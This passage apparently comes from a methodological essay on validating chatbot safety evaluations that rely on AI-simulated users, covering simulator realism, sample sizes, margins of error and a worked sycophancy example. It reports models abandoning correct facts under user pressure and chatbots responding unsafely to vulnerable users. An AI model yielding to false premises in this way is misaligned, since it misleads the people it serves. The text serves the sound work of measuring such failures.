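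To train the Actor, the researchers had the Observer read each simulated conversation and try to reconstruct the network from it, then trained the Actor toward conversations that led to more accurate reconstructions. This rewards the Actor for expressing the network clearly but doesn't test whether the network is correct, so a simulator built on a mistaken theory of anxiety could score just as well. The Actor's training also began with 423 conversations between two language models, not transcripts of real therapy.

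Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed *SimAI* and three other simulators for 15 minutes each, and gave *SimAI* the highest score for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. One participant liked its short, tired answers, such as "Numb" and "Not sure". But it scored 3.87 for staying in its role, compared with 4.47 for the best alternative, perhaps because its behaviour varied more. The researchers acknowledge that a realistic impression doesn't prove that the simulated mechanisms match those of real patients, and they recommend checking the mechanisms against long-term records of human conversations.

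The simulated patients in the alcohol study also react according to a psychological theory. After each message from the therapist, the model interprets it from the patient's point of view and updates ten ratings, such as hopelessness and confidence about not drinking. It then chooses a way to cope and writes a reply. When the researchers tested the simulated patients with a deliberately cruel AI therapist, every one dropped out after the first session. The reaction was in the right direction, but the test can't confirm that its size was right, because some real patients would probably come back for a second session.

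Simulators can also fail by using knowledge that the people they simulate lack. Huang found that an instruction to use only the knowledge a user had shown reduced a simulated user's tendency to correct false claims, but didn't eliminate it. To follow the instruction, the model has to avoid using knowledge it still has. An evaluator can test for this by having the chatbot make false claims on specialist subjects, then comparing how often simulated users object with how often people without specialist knowledge do.

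The simulated user's knowledge of the test may be a bigger problem. In ImpactBench, the simulated user is given the name of the behaviour being tested, part of its definition and a description of what counts as failure. A real student asking which course to take isn't told that the chatbot fails if it makes the decision for them. The simulated user in *SPINE* has less information, because it can't see the judge's scores or the target model's reasoning. In a realistic test, the simulated user should have only the information a real user would have. A red-teaming tool may need more, but the failure rate it measures is then for a tester who knows what to look for.

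### A validation procedure

An evaluator should start by writing down the claim the results are meant to support. "The model is safe for teenagers" is too vague to test. A more testable claim is "In conversations with 13- to 17-year-olds who ask about medication, the model gives unsafe dosing advice less than 1% of the time", which specifies the users, the subject, the failure and the rate. The evaluator should also record the model version and system prompt, since changing either can change the results.

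The table matches the three kinds of claim discussed earlier to the human evidence that each one needs.

| Claim | What the simulated user must get right | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can fail in this way | A person could plausibly send the messages that led to the failure | People who know such users review the messages |
| The model fails in 5% of such conversations | The mix of users, how they react and when they leave | Failure rates from a representative group of people |
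| Model A fails less often than Model B | Its errors must not favour either model | People talk to both models |

For the first claim, an evaluator might only need to review a few transcripts carefully. The other two require people to attempt a random sample of the scenarios with the same chatbots. The evaluator should assign people to chatbots at random and let them stop whenever they like without losing money. Otherwise, the study will measure how long people continue when they are paid to.

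The number of people depends on how precise the answer has to be. The usual margin of error for a percentage is about:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent conversations. If a chatbot fails in 20% of 100 conversations, the margin is 7.8 percentage points either way. With 400, it is 3.9 points. Ten conversations with the same person provide less information than ten with different people, because one person tends to react similarly each time.

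Next, the evaluator compares the distributions of features such as message length, the users' reactions and the final outcomes for real and simulated users. The two-part test described earlier covers much of this. To compare reactions, an evaluator could randomly instruct the chatbot to correct the user in some conversations and agree in others, then compare how the replies affect real and simulated users. Random assignment makes it less likely that a difference in reactions comes from the subject of the conversation or the kind of person who got each reply.

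The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference between simulated and real users is acceptable. A result of "no significant difference" can just mean the study was too small. If people experience a failure in 5 of 50 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. A simulator's rate of 17% would fall within that range but could still be far from the true rate.

To check a ranking of models, evaluators should have people talk to several of them, including two that scored close together with simulated users. They should also retest all the models with a different simulator. Weilnhammer and colleagues did part of this when they retested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest chatbot in SIM-VAIL, with GPT-5 instead of Claude as the simulated user and judge. Its score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.90 out of 10. That was still below the runner-up's 3.02,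 but the runner-up's score came from the original test and might also have changed with GPT-5, so the comparison can't fully confirm the ranking.

Evaluators can't independently test a simulator with the same human data they used to improve it. For example, in the later version of *VERA-MH*, the developers made the simulated users less wordy and less polite, and told them to leave if they didn't expect any more useful information. Many then ended their conversations in apparent frustration. To find out whether the simulated users leave at the right times, the developers would need conversations they hadn't used to adjust the prompt, preferably with different people and scenarios. If the simulator fails this test and the developers fix it, they need new data for the next test.

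Finally, the evaluator should report results separately for relevant groups, such as teenagers and adults, or people writing in their first and second languages. Seshadri and colleagues found that a simulator's average can be about right for one group and more than ten points off for another. If a group is too small for a useful estimate, the evaluator should say so instead of reporting only the overall average.

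The mix of simulated users also affects the overall failure rate. Clinicians made 30% of the *VERA-MH* users high risk, 30% medium risk, 30% low risk and 10% no risk, and the researchers then assigned most other characteristics at random. This covers many situations, but in real life social isolation, past suicidal thoughts and current risk often occur together. To estimate a failure rate for the public, the researchers would have to weight the results by how common each kind of user is. The alcohol study partly did this by giving more simulated sessions to the more common types of drinker.

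### Validating one sycophancy evaluation

*SPINE*'s test of 100 questions with false premises can illustrate the procedure. The table shows how often four commercial models had failed by each of three points in the conversation.

| Model | After the first answer | By turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
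| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |

Each failure in the first column is a failure to give the correct fact, not sycophancy, because the user has only asked a question at that point.

The transcripts are already good evidence that these models can give in to pressure. Tang and colleagues had a person check 100 of the judge model's verdicts, and the person agreed with 88% of them. A developer could also ask people to review the user's messages, which are single sentences in everyday language.

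Estimating how often this happens to real users takes more work. The developer first needs people who actually hold the false beliefs. It could ask a large group the factual questions, select people who confidently give a wrong answer, and randomly assign each one to a model. Participants would discuss the subject with the model for as long as they liked, and the developer would explain the correct answer afterwards. For questions like how traffic lights detect cars, the risk of harm is low.

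Suppose that 80% of people stop after the first answer, 15% keep objecting until turn 5, and 5% continue to turn 25. These percentages are invented. If the simulated user's objections are as persuasive as people's, the overall failure rate for GPT-5.6 Terra would be:

0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 25% + 0.05 × 65% = 8.6%

The same calculation gives 12.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. All four rates are far lower than the headline results at turn 25. DeepSeek replaces Gemini as the model that fails most often, because it made more mistakes in its first answers. But the 1.2-point gap between them is much too small to be meaningful with 100 questions.

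The human conversations would test this calculation's assumption. If GPT-5.6 Terra gave in to only 10% of the people who objected until turn 5, compared with 25% of the simulated users who did, the simulated users' arguments would be too persuasive. People who persist might also pick different questions or hold their beliefs more strongly, so the developer should compare real and simulated users on the same questions.

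The simulated user in *SPINE* would fail a comparison of reactions, since its instructions don't allow it to accept a correction. The developer could keep those instructions and limit the claim to users who never give in, or let the simulated user be convinced and use half of the human conversations to adjust how often that happens. The other half, with different people and questions, would show whether the adjustment works.

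Ranking the models would require a fairly large study. With 100 people for each model, the 8.7-point difference between GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a margin of error of about 9 points. With 400 for each, the margin would be about 4.6 points, small enough to detect that difference but not the one between DeepSeek and Gemini. If the developer divided each model's 400 people into four equal age groups, the margin within each group would again be about 9 points.

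### When testing on people would be unethical

Researchers can't test a simulator's accuracy by exposing suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, but they can check parts of the simulator in other ways.

Existing conversations are the best source, if people have agreed to share them or a company can analyse them with proper privacy protections. Researchers can take each point where a chatbot challenged a belief, agreed with it or suggested getting help, and compare the real user's next message with a simulated one. The judging stage of *VERA-MH* can also score real conversations, so a developer could compare failures in its own records with failures in the simulation. However, the records may involve an older chatbot, and people who donate their logs after being harmed are not typical users.

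*SimAI* suggests comparing simulated conversations with ones in which experts play vulnerable users. This comparison could show whether the simulator reveals symptoms too readily or uses the wrong language, but it is less useful for predicting harm. According to Steenstra and colleagues, research on people who play patients in clinical training has not shown that these exercises can detect or predict whether treatment will harm someone.

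Researchers could also test a similar reaction in a safer situation. For example, they might ask adults to discuss an everyday worry with a chatbot and measure whether a sympathetic reply calms them as much as it calms simulated users. A simulator that fails this test is unlikely to simulate people in a crisis reliably, but passing would not guarantee that it can, since people can react very differently when they are desperate.

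People who have recovered from a crisis may be willing to read simulated conversations and mark where they would have stopped, argued or hidden something. Researchers should provide them with support and let them choose what to read. Their memories of the crisis are imperfect, but they know things about it that a clinician may never have heard.

If researchers still don't know how real users would react, they can test several possibilities and report each result. Suppose a chatbot fails in 3% of conversations when simulated users accept an offer of help, 8% when they ignore it and 12% when they reject it. If those are the only realistic reactions, and the simulation of each is accurate, the overall failure rate must be between 3% and 12%. The researchers shouldn't average the three figures unless they know how common each reaction is. Even without knowing that, they can conclude that Model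 A fails less often overall than Model B if Model A fails less often after every reaction and users react to both models in the same proportions.
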